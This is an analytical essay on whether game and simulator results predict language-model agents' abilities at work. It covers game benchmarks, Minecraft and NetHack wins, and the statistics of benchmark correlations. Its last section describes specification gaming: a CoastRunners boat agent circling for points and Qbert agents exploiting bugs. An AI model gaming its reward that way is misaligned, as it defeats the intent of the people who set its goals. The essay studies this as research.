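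The best check on a simulator is to try it with agents and tasks its developers did not use. SIMPLER's developers built it to agree with real robots, yet its average rank correlation was only 0.40 when other researchers tested newer programs on their own tasks. The small number of programs and differences between the set-ups may explain part of the drop. Still, if nobody has checked a simulator against the agents in question, a rank correlation between 0.4 and 0.7 is a safer guess than 0.9.

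## Do open-world and video games predict what language-model agents can do at work?

Minecraft and Pokémon don't copy a workplace the way a robot simulator copies the place where the robot will work, so a language model's result in one of these games has no obvious counterpart at work to compare it with. Anyone who draws a conclusion about work from such a result has to argue that the game and the job need some of the same abilities, such as keeping track of a long task, recovering from mistakes or learning how an unfamiliar system behaves. Results from 2025 and 2026 are a fairly good test of that argument. Without special help, the leading models in 2025 failed at almost every video game they tried, although they were already good at programming. By late 2026 the leading models had finished several famous games.

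### NetHack and Minecraft as early tests

NetHack is a game that generates a new dungeon for every attempt. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom, carry it back to the top and then offer it to a god on a further level. Death ends the attempt. Meta built a version for training AI agents, but agents struggled with it, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026). As of 2020, Ryan, Khan and Wilson knew of only two wins by bots. One of those bots won in 2019 by predicting and manipulating the game's random numbers, a trick that the developers soon blocked. Its win still holds the speed record on a popular public server, so a record alone doesn't show what an agent can do.

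In Minecraft, players dig and build in a landscape made of blocks, with no fixed route. For years researchers focused on obtaining diamonds, which requires making a series of increasingly good tools. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) trace this work in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. MineRL, a collection of recorded human games, came with a competition to train agents to obtain diamonds with limited practice. Video PreTraining later learned to use a keyboard and mouse from online videos and made diamond tools. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds from scratch through reinforcement learning.

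In Voyager, a language model instead wrote short programs to control the character and saved the useful ones in a library of skills. This let Voyager draw on what the model already knew about Minecraft and programming. The best-documented success of 2026 used the same approach.

### How a language model plays

A language model can't press buttons, so a harness has to connect it to the game. This is simplest when the game is made of text. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025) uses 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player reads a description and types a command. These games can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions, and the model can't use outside tools during the test.

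Action games are harder to test models on because a model may take several seconds to reply. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore pauses the game after every second of play. During the pause, the model receives a description of the game, recent screenshots, its recent actions and the notes it has written to itself. It replies with new notes and five lists of key presses, one for each fifth of the next second. The harness then carries out the key presses, and the episode ends after 120 of these rounds.

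Other harnesses may also describe the scene in words, find a route across the map or turn "mine the nearest iron" into dozens of separate movements. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent that issues high-level commands gets different support than one that uses a keyboard and mouse, so two agents that finish the same game may have played very different amounts of it themselves.

### Almost no progress in 2025

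*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten games with as little help as possible. The games include Doom II, Civilization, Pokémon Crystal and three secret titles. A model sees the raw screen and gets the controls and the aim of the game, but no hints or maps. Its score is the share of each game it completes, measured by checkpoints from video walkthroughs and averaged over all ten. The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each scored 0.48 per cent.

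Both models' scores came entirely from one checkpoint, 4.8 per cent of the way through Kirby's Dream Land. They reached no checkpoint in the other nine games, so their average across all ten was 0.48 per cent. None of the seven models scored anything in the secret games. An agent can advance a little without reaching a checkpoint, but Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand and found that the agents never got past the very beginning. The interface was usable, since a human player completed the first levels of a few games with only the information the models had.

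Slow replies were part of the problem, because the scene had often changed before the model's action arrived. The best score rose to 1.6 per cent in a version of the benchmark that pauses while the model thinks. But this version has only three test games, and reaching the same Kirby checkpoint while scoring zero in the other two games gives an average of exactly 1.6 per cent, so pausing seems to have helped the models very little. Three of the original games, including Pokémon Crystal, don't require quick reactions, and the two best models scored zero in all three.

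AI GameStore gave models an easier task and compared them with people. Ying and colleagues chose 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the computer-game shop Steam, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 program simplified versions with feedback from human players. They kept 90 per cent of the games private to make it harder for AI developers to train on them. Then 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes a game, and seven models played all 100. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score and took at least 12 times as long.

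That figure is a geometric mean. The researchers set the median human score in each game to 100, raise any score below 1 to 1, multiply all 100 scores together and take the hundredth root. Suppose a model scores 1 on 35 of the games and 27 on the other 65. Its geometric mean is 27 to the power of 0.65, or about 8.5, while its ordinary average is 17.9. The real results were roughly similar to this example. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of games, scored between 10 and 30 per cent of the human median in most of the rest, and beat the median in a handful of easy games.

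The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. They could write notes to themselves, but apparently didn't keep enough of what they needed. Two minutes of play shows how quickly a player learns a new game. That is useful to know about an agent on its first day at a job, but it is weak evidence of how much the agent would learn in a month.

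### What a better harness can add

At about the time of VideoGameBench, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in a project called Gemini Plays Pokémon, which gave the model tools for finding routes, hints about the game and a memory. Without such help, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal on VideoGameBench. The comparison isn't exact, since the two Pokémon games differ, each model had only one attempt, and the benchmark stops a run that makes too little progress. Still, it is hard to tell from the completed game alone how much of the achievement was the model's. By September 2026 Pokémon had become a routine demonstration. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an account by AI engineers with early access to that OpenAI model, lists it among the standard items at the launch.

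A cleaner comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games in which the agent has to work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both ran at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

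| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Moving from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the standard harness. Changing the harness at the same effort added 36 to 60 points and cut the cost. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them down in its own compact shorthand, and used those notes to plan.

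The provider adapter contains nothing specific to these games and only preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Some of what looked like poor memory in AI GameStore may therefore have been caused by the harness, since the models there also had to rely on notes and recent history, though they were older and played different games. If a company's software discards a capable model's reasoning between steps, the low game score would predict its agent's performance better than the high one.

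### A dragon in 27 hours

The most detailed account of a success comes from Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In October 2026 they reported that four agents, all running Gemini 4 Argon, had started in a randomly generated world and killed the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss. The agents had one paragraph of instructions about the goal and no assigned roles. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes and used about $520 worth of tokens at introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices.

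The agents played Minecraft through code and text, without seeing the game. Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program that controlled its character through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. It then received a text report of the character's position, health and possessions, or an error message, and wrote the next program. The team wrote 2,783 programs over the run. The agents also had the tools they use for software work, including version control and a shared memory.

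They used that memory well. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function, and all four wrote programs containing a small function that avoids it, 655 in total. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, an agent threw two magical eyes, which fly towards the stronghold, from different places. It recorded their directions and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the base and only 43 metres from the right room. When a teammate later drowned while carrying all twelve eyes needed to open the portal, another agent picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

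But the team's members also died 605 times, or once per agent every 11 minutes, and 22 per cent of their programs ended in an error. One agent burned to death and, a second later, sent a message saying it was returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, a vital ingredient. A teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. Deaths in Minecraft usually do limited harm, because a dead character returns to its bed and can often recover what it dropped. A company would not let an agent run for 27 hours if it ruined customer records as often.

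The agents fought the dragon for hours before one of them pointed out, about 21 hours into the run, that crystals on top of the surrounding pillars kept restoring its health. Ordinary guides to the game explain this, and Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so the agents apparently failed to use information the model probably already had. They then destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

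Faldor and colleagues argue that complex software projects and business tasks demand the same long-horizon programming and coordination. This is plausible, because the agents wrote and debugged software for more than a day. But the researchers didn't give the same team of agents any paid work, so they didn't measure how well the result carries over. They also acknowledge other limits. The difficulty was set to Easy, the library revealed things a human player can't see, such as blocks hidden behind rock, and there was only one run, so we don't know how often the team would succeed.

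### Wins that are hard to repeat

GPT-6 Astra beat NetHack on 21 September 2026. It played on a public server through a terminal and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). In January, Kenny had believed that a win would require a carefully handmade harness, but Astra built the harness itself, and Kenny did not read the code.

Kenny likes NetHack as a test because a model can explain a monster or an item well and then fail to act on that knowledge. Astra's win shows progress on this problem under harsher conditions than in Minecraft, since one death ends the game. However, Astra could consult the game's source code. Ryan and colleagues describe the wins by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters.

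Their company, Antithesis, sells bug-finding software and has a rival approach to promote. Its search system now finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons. That is far better than one win in three, but the system does it by searching many possible continuations of a game it can reproduce exactly. An agent at work usually can't test many versions of an email on a customer before choosing which one to send.

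Repeated games give a better idea of reliability than a single win. Epoch AI, a research group, built a benchmark called SpireClimb from Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player fights up a tower. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models could barely win a few months earlier but now win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. A single win at the easiest setting could lead someone to badly overestimate how the same model would do at the hardest.

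GPT-6 Astra also completed the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571 in tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. It did less well in a 141-hour Minecraft test, although it got further than any other AI system. After a creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up, it spent several hours farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. A similar lapse at work might be harder to spot than a crash, because an agent that stays busy appears to be making progress.

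Large teams can also hinder themselves. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, reports that teams of 50 agents failed after becoming bureaucratic. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing world, on 100 tasks that each take more than 50 rounds. Each agent had its own role and abilities and could learn about the others' plans only through messages. The best of four models completed 52 per cent of the tasks. Common failures included confusing roles and losing track of a shared plan. Most of the models were small and cheap, so stronger ones might do better. But the success of four Gemini agents is clearly a poor basis for predicting how 50 would perform.

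### Was poor play a false alarm?

Poor results at playing video games have mostly been a misleading guide to programming ability. In AI GameStore, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the games, which took about half an hour each, including the rounds of human feedback. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model from the same company, scored less than 10 per cent of the human level when it tried to play them. Anyone who judged the models only by their play would have missed a programming skill that people were already paying for. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake. They noted that models did well on hard programming and mathematics tests, and used games to look for abilities that those tests might miss.

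By September 2026, the engineers at Latent.Space had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks with GPT-6 Astra and considered it a fully capable AI engineer. They say it could choose and train other models, label data, and deploy and debug whole systems, for less than $6 an hour. But they were enthusiastic early users who picked their own tasks, and they didn't compare Astra with human engineers under controlled conditions. Luo and colleagues mention two cases from the games business. An Anthropic engineer reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had produced the first version of a browser-based shooting game from one prompt in about eight hours, and the company Playco reported using Astra in a tool that built three playable prototypes.

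If anything, programming ability seems to have predicted success in games better than the reverse. Models became good at programming first, then used it to win games. Gemini's agents played Minecraft by writing code, and Astra wrote the software it used to play NetHack. Programming ability can't fully explain these results, because a good coding agent still has to decide what its programs should do. But winning this way is weak independent evidence that a model can program, since it largely repeats what programming tests had already shown.

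Poor play was a more accurate warning about perception. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent does, remains much harder than playing through code. Their team's success through code is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform in jobs that require watching a changing screen or a camera feed. The weakness may not matter in the many office tasks that can be done with text and files.

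The evidence on memory is mixed. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a better harness can remove much of the problem, and the Minecraft agents kept useful notes for more than a day. Latent.Space reports that Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. But an agent with good storage may still fail to recall the right fact when it needs it, as happened with the dragon's crystals.

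Learning on the job is the hardest of these abilities to judge. The Minecraft agents learned in a practical sense. They wrote down rules for fighting the dragon, such as never waiting on the platform where they arrived, and improved after many defeats, but all within one project with one goal. An employee also has to carry lessons from one project to the next and notice when an old lesson no longer applies. Yao complained that agent tests in general don't measure this, and none of these games tests it over weeks or months.

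### Coding as a well-behaved game

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues count programming as a game, with clear rules and goals, that models have practised extensively. According to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's account of their paper, AI's abilities remain limited outside such well-structured domains. On this view, models' success at programming is specialised, like AlphaZero's at chess, and their poor game results were a better guide to their general ability than their programming was.

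Researchers quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* propose testing agents on unfamiliar games. An agent can't rely on having seen many examples of a new game, but the rules are still fixed and the setting is simple. If it can't cope even there, they argue, it is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. They predict "almost certain failure" for a language model facing a game it has not seen. They add that apparent successes in well-known games often depend on game-specific software around the model, and that performance drops sharply without it.

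The proposed standard requires an agent to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store without having trained on it, in about as much playing time as a person would need. Popular Science reports that in earlier research, an agent trained by reinforcement learning might need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game. A typical person works out even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours.

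The results of late 2026 contradict part of this. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games with no instructions, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent even with the standard harness, which is far from almost certain failure. The better harness wasn't specific to those games. The NetHack harness was specific to its game, but the model wrote it, so it makes sense to count that help as part of the model's achievement.

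Most of the famous victories don't refute Togelius, though, because people have written about Minecraft, NetHack and Pokémon for decades and the models were trained on much of that writing. Gemini's agents finished in less than the 45 hours that the website HowLongToBeat gives as a human median, but four of them played at once, for a total of about 109 player-hours, and they had detailed knowledge of the game from the start. ARC-AGI-3 is the relevant counterexample, but its games are abstract, turn-based and far simpler than a new commercial title with a story, a moving 3D world and tens of hours of play. AI GameStore is closer to the proposed test because it draws on games from the same shops, but it uses simplified versions and two-minute episodes, and its low scores come from 2025 models, which are too old to show whether Togelius is still right.

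Inferring real-world ability from games is also a problem, whatever the scores. Togelius and colleagues say that all well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". If so, a new game is easier than the real world for people in particular, because its designers could count on players recognising a ladder, expecting things to fall and guessing that a glowing door leads somewhere. A model may lack those intuitions and still be good at a job that mostly involves documents and code, so failing at the game does not show that it would fail at the job.

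Unfamiliar games are still the better test for some purposes. An employer who wants an agent to write ordinary web software learns more from a programming test, but one who wants it to run an in-house system that nobody has described online needs to know whether it can work out rules by experiment. A famous game can't show that, because the agent may remember the answer. Even a good score on an unfamiliar game wouldn't show whether the agent can judge its own success, because the game signals when it has won and many jobs provide no such signal.

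## How closely do game scores track other scores across language models?

Measuring how well a game ranks language models requires results from several models, so a single win at Minecraft or NetHack isn't enough. Three recent projects have compared several models' scores on games with their scores on other tests. Most of those tests are also benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics problems, so a high correlation shows only that two benchmarks agree. The exception is a comparison with forecasting leaderboards, which score models' predictions against real events.

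### Six games and twenty benchmarks

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models on Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney. Without a supporting harness, 40 per cent of the runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play. In Sokoban, seven of the ten models scored zero, so their scores could not be used to rank them against each other.

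The benchmark's harness describes the board in text, keeps a record of recent moves and supplies written reflections on past mistakes. With this help, 86.7 per cent of runs beat random play. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, found that the board description mattered most in Sokoban and Tetris, while memory tended to help in 2048 and Candy Crush. Most of these scores are averages of only three runs. The harness also makes the ranking slightly harder to interpret, because OpenAI's o3 wrote the reflections, so a weaker model's score depends partly on o3's judgement.

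The team then compared how eight of the models ranked on the games and on 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban rankings correlated strongly with mathematics and coding, Tetris and 2048 with puzzle tests, and Ace Attorney with a language test. The team left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much between runs. In Ace Attorney, the models whose output most resembled fan transcripts of the game initially did best, which suggests that they remembered the plot. This link disappeared when the team changed the names, reworded the story and required the models to reason.

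*LMGAME-BENCH* also tried to explain each game's ranking as a weighted mix of other abilities, and concluded that Sokoban, Tetris and 2048 depend mainly on mathematics and coding. Eight models are far too few for this, because a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight points fairly well by luck. The weights are also unstable. For Tetris, the weight for mathematics fell from 1.98 to 0.005 when the team replaced the language and physics tests with knowledge and puzzle tests, and puzzles received nearly all the weight.

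### Exploring unfamiliar worlds

AutumnBench tests whether an agent can work out the rules of a world it has never seen. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built 43 small grid worlds that the agent first explores with no goal or score. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes or create a particular arrangement.

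The human baseline is 90.2 per cent, based on the 80th-percentile score from 20 attempts at each problem. The best of the five models in the main study, o3, scored 27.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 39.9 per cent. People restarted every world at least once and often repeated their earlier actions afterwards, apparently to test an idea. Claude 4 Sonnet did not restart 31 of the 43 worlds.

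The models' AutumnBench ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with a software benchmark and 0.26 with a mathematics contest. These figures are much less different than they look, so they are weak evidence that exploring an unfamiliar world is more like debugging than like solving equations, though that may be true.

### What five or six models can show

A correlation from a few models could easily have come out differently with a few others. The usual way to estimate by how much is the Fisher transform, which converts the correlation r into a number z whose error is roughly the same size whatever the value of r:

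z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.9 among five models, Fisher's z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1/√2, or 0.71. The 95 per cent interval for z is 1.47 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or 0.09 to 2.86. This converts back to a correlation between 0.09 and 0.99, so the true relationship could be almost absent or almost perfect. The method is only approximate with five models, but a better formula could not make up for the small sample. With 30 models, the interval would be 0.80 to 0.95.

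Both AutumnBench figures are consistent with a comparison of the six models that Warrier and colleagues scored. With six models, the interval is about 0.28 to 0.99 for the software benchmark and −0.70 to 0.88 for the mathematics contest. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Another AutumnBench comparison reached a perfect 1.00, but it had only three models, which would fall in the same order by chance one time in six.

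Picking the best of many correlations makes the problem worse, as it could with the 22 settings tried for Habitat. *LMGAME-BENCH* compared five games with 20 benchmarks, which produced 100 correlations. With eight models, the highest of one game's 20 correlations would typically be about 0.67 even if the game and the benchmarks were all unrelated. Real benchmarks overlap, so there are fewer independent chances for a lucky result. But a researcher who first looks for the highest correlation and then explains why Sokoban scores correlate with coding scores may still be explaining luck.

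### Forecasts in a strategy game

In *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious of the three projects, models mostly predict a game instead of playing it. The game is Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The researchers generated 475 worlds run by the game's own computer players. At 1,900 points in these worlds, a model reads a report of recent history and answers questions. Some questions require forecasts, such as how large a treasury will be in 120 turns. Others are about hidden facts, such as which civilisation is the most aggressive. The hardest are about what would change if, say, someone destroyed a city. The researchers can check those answers by reloading the saved game and running it with and without the change.

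Li and colleagues combined the results into one score per model and compared it with four leaderboards for real-world forecasting. They report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with these leaderboards and a lower correlation, 0.76, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model ability. They conclude that the game measures forecasting skill and not just general ability.

That conclusion rests on the wrong comparison. Anyone who wants to predict forecasting skill needs to know whether the game predicts it better than the general index does. The study's appendix gives the figures for this comparison. In the table below, the number of models is in brackets, and the intervals come from the Fisher transform.

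| Forecasting leaderboard | Correlation with game, all matched models | 95% interval | Correlation with game, models that have an index score | Correlation with general index, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench Tournament | 0.87 (4) | −0.56 to 1.00 | 0.87 (4) | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench Preliminary | 0.93 (5) | 0.27 to 1.00 | 0.92 (4) | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 0.95 (5) | 0.45 to 1.00 | 0.95 (5) | 0.99 |
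| Prophet Arena | 0.79 (6) | −0.07 to 0.98 | 0.51 (3) | −0.65 |

On three of the four leaderboards, the general index predicts forecasting scores slightly better than the game does. The game is the better predictor on Prophet Arena, but that comparison includes only three models.

The study has two other weaknesses, both disclosed in its appendix. The team fixed the weights in the game score without reference to the leaderboards, but chose which leaderboard entries to count after looking at existing results. The two ForecastBench tables also overlap. Still, a test that pools all four leaderboards gives a correlation of 0.73, and shuffled scores would match that less than 1 per cent of the time. The game scores therefore probably do correlate with real forecasting ability, but the pooled test doesn't rule out that this is only because some models are better at nearly everything.

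### Why nearly all scores rise together

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they explained this with a general factor, g. The simplest version for language models, which *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out, treats each score as general ability plus noise:

score of model i on test j = λⱼ × gᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and εᵢⱼ (the noise) is everything else. If all scores are standardized and the noise is unrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, a game with a loading of 0.9 and a job with a loading of 0.85 will have a correlation of 0.765, even if the game requires no skill specific to the job.

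The general factor is large in language models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in a recent set of benchmark scores. The share was almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and 75 per cent in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It reached 90 per cent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, the share is usually 40 to 60 per cent.

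A share of 79.4 per cent would result if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.78. A correlation of 0.8 between a game and some other test is therefore unremarkable, since it is roughly what two ordinary benchmarks have with each other.

General ability doesn't explain all the differences between models' scores, so a game could measure something else. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three factors that were stronger than chance would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard knowledge test, although that figure may be based on as few as five models.

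The size of the factor also depends on which models researchers include. If a panel runs from weak models to very strong ones, any two sensible tests will agree on most of the order. In the FutureEval comparison, for example, three of the five models scored between 12.9 and 15.8 on real forecasting questions, while the other two scored 5.8 and −0.3. The correlation with the game is 0.95 across all five models but 0.68 among the strongest three, and three models with unrelated scores would reach 0.68 about one time in four. Li and colleagues found that the correlation stayed above 0.93 when they removed any one model, but this always leaves at least one weak model to keep it high. The ForecastBench Tournament comparison has only one weak model, and without it the correlation can drop to 0.455.

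Comparing scores across a wide range of models is reasonable if the aim is to tell good models from bad ones. But most buyers are choosing between a few leading models, and the high correlation mostly disappears among those.

### Taking general ability out

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal general ability. With x for the game, y for the job and z for a general index:

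r(xy, given z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)]

Suppose that the index measures general ability perfectly in the invented example above, so it has a correlation of 0.9 with the game and 0.85 with the job. If the game and the job have a correlation of 0.80, slightly more than the 0.765 that general ability alone would produce, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.765) / √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.035 / 0.230, or about 0.15. Someone who saw only the 0.80 would badly overrate the game, because the index alone accounts for 72.3 per cent of the variation in job performance and adding the game raises this only to 72.9 per cent.

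The scores that Li and colleagues publish allow the same calculation. For FutureEval, controlling for the general index lowers the correlation between the game and the leaderboard from 0.95 to 0.36. In a panel this small, unrelated scores would reach 0.36 about one time in three. Controlling for the game instead leaves a correlation of 0.87 between the index and the leaderboard. For the two ForecastBench tables, the game's partial correlations are about 0.9 or higher, but both tables use the same four models, and with four models unrelated scores would reach 0.9 about one time in seven. The game may well add information beyond the general index, but these panels are too small to tell.

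Even a sizeable partial correlation could overstate how much a game measures beyond general ability, because no index measures general ability perfectly. Suppose the game, the job and the index each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and the rest of each score is random noise. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.81, and the partial correlation between game and job, controlling for the index, is 0.45, although the game measures nothing beyond general ability. The game still improves the prediction, but only because it is a second measure of general ability, and another general test would do as well.

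Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, among other things, but that control would not be enough by itself. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier factor study in which the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in benchmark results, but model size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor.

As further evidence that their game measures more than general ability, Li and colleagues cite the models' scores on questions about hidden facts, which correlate only weakly with the general index (rank correlations of 0.07 for personality traits and 0.15 for the rules of the world). But the models were nearly guessing on these questions. They ordered pairs of civilisations correctly on traits such as aggression 50 to 56 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Scores that vary so little between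 models may correlate weakly with almost anything, so this is not good evidence of a separate skill.

### Training a model on a game

Another way to separate a game's own skills from general ability is to train one model on the game and see what else improves. The model's size and original training stay the same, so they can't explain the difference. *LMGAME-BENCH* did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using PPO to train one copy on 6 × 6 Sokoban boards with a single box and another on a tiny version of Tetris. The table shows success rates in per cent.

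| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, two block types | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a picture in text | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Stacking blocks, described in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

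Most of the gain on WebShop, a simulated web shop, depends on the required response format, though it looks like the most useful result. For the scores in the table, the model had to write out its thoughts in a set format before acting. Without that requirement, the untrained model completed 37.9 per cent of the shopping tasks, about twice as many as the Sokoban-trained model completed with it. A model trained and tested without the format reached 43.8 per cent. That gain of 5.9 points, compared with 12.1 with the format, could be luck because there were only 256 test cases.

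In a talk about *Lmgame Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues asked whether training had taught the model only the format. They point out that the Sokoban-trained model scored 29.5 per cent on the picture version of the block-stacking problem, while the untrained model scored 9.0 and 12.8 per cent in the two formats. This suggests that some planning skill did transfer to a similar kind of problem. They also noticed a weakness in SPIRAL, another project that reports wide benefits from training on games. SPIRAL's starting scores for one model were much lower than those the model's developer had published, and a low starting score makes any improvement look larger.

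Across the eight models, those that ranked higher on Sokoban also tended to rank higher on mathematics and coding. But training a model on Sokoban didn't improve its mathematics and seems to have made it worse at database queries. The simplest explanation is that strong models are good at both Sokoban and mathematics for other reasons, such as better general training. The experiment doesn't support the idea that Sokoban measures the skills needed for coding. It can't settle the matter, though, because it used a small model and a toy version of the game, and longer training on harder puzzles might have wider effects.

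### What a game adds to a general index

Nobody has shown that game scores add much to a good general index for ranking models. The index tracked three of the four forecasting leaderboards more closely than game scores did, and those are the only comparisons here with anything outside a benchmark. A convincing test would need perhaps 30 models of similar strength, a real-world outcome chosen in advance and a general index as the baseline. Developers may not release 30 comparable models in a year, so researchers may have to combine results over time.

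Games are more useful for finding particular weaknesses, which an overall index averages away. In CivWorldBench, nine of the eleven models in the main comparison predicted the effects of changes much less accurately than someone who always answered "no effect". They tended to revise their forecasts about as much after a trivial change as after an important one. The general index doesn't show this weakness, or the 50-point gap between people and Claude Opus 4.6 in AutumnBench's unfamiliar worlds.

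Combined game scores can hide such differences too. Li and colleagues had four models advise another model playing Freeciv. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster, but players that followed its advice did slightly worse than those that reviewed their own plans. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 seemed to help, and these two were better at working out hidden facts. The differences are small and uncertain, but a company that wants an AI adviser would learn more from testing models' advice on its own decisions than from their places on a forecasting leaderboard.

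## Did cheating by game-playing agents foretell cheating by deployed agents?

Games have been more useful for warning of failures than for ranking language models. The best-known warning is about specification gaming, which means meeting a stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. By 2020, researchers had collected dozens of cases, many from games, and predicted that more capable systems would do the same on tasks that matter.

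### Loopholes in four games

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used those points as the reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

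A boat can score more by circling than by racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a race lasts two minutes and the course has 40 targets worth 100 points each, so a boat that races properly and hits them all scores 4,000. The three lagoon targets reappear every 7.5 seconds, so a circling boat can hit all three 16 times and score 16 × 3 × 100 = 4,800. Training rewards only points, so an agent that discovers the circle will tend to keep circling.

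A bonus of just over 800 points for finishing should close this loophole if the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones. Most agents trained this way value later rewards less, as the agent in the four-square corridor did with its factor of 0.9. If a point loses 1 per cent of its value for every second the agent waits, a bonus at the end of the race is worth only 30 per cent of its face value at the start. The circling boat collects its extra points throughout the race, so they lose less value, and the bonus would have to be about 1,560 points to outweigh them.

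Other agents found bugs in the Atari game Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on it with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring networks and varies them. One agent kept jumping off the edge to lure an enemy after it. It lost a life each time, but the points for the enemy's death earned the life back. Another agent finished the first level and then hopped about in a seemingly random pattern until the cubes began to blink. It collected close to a million points without reaching the second level.

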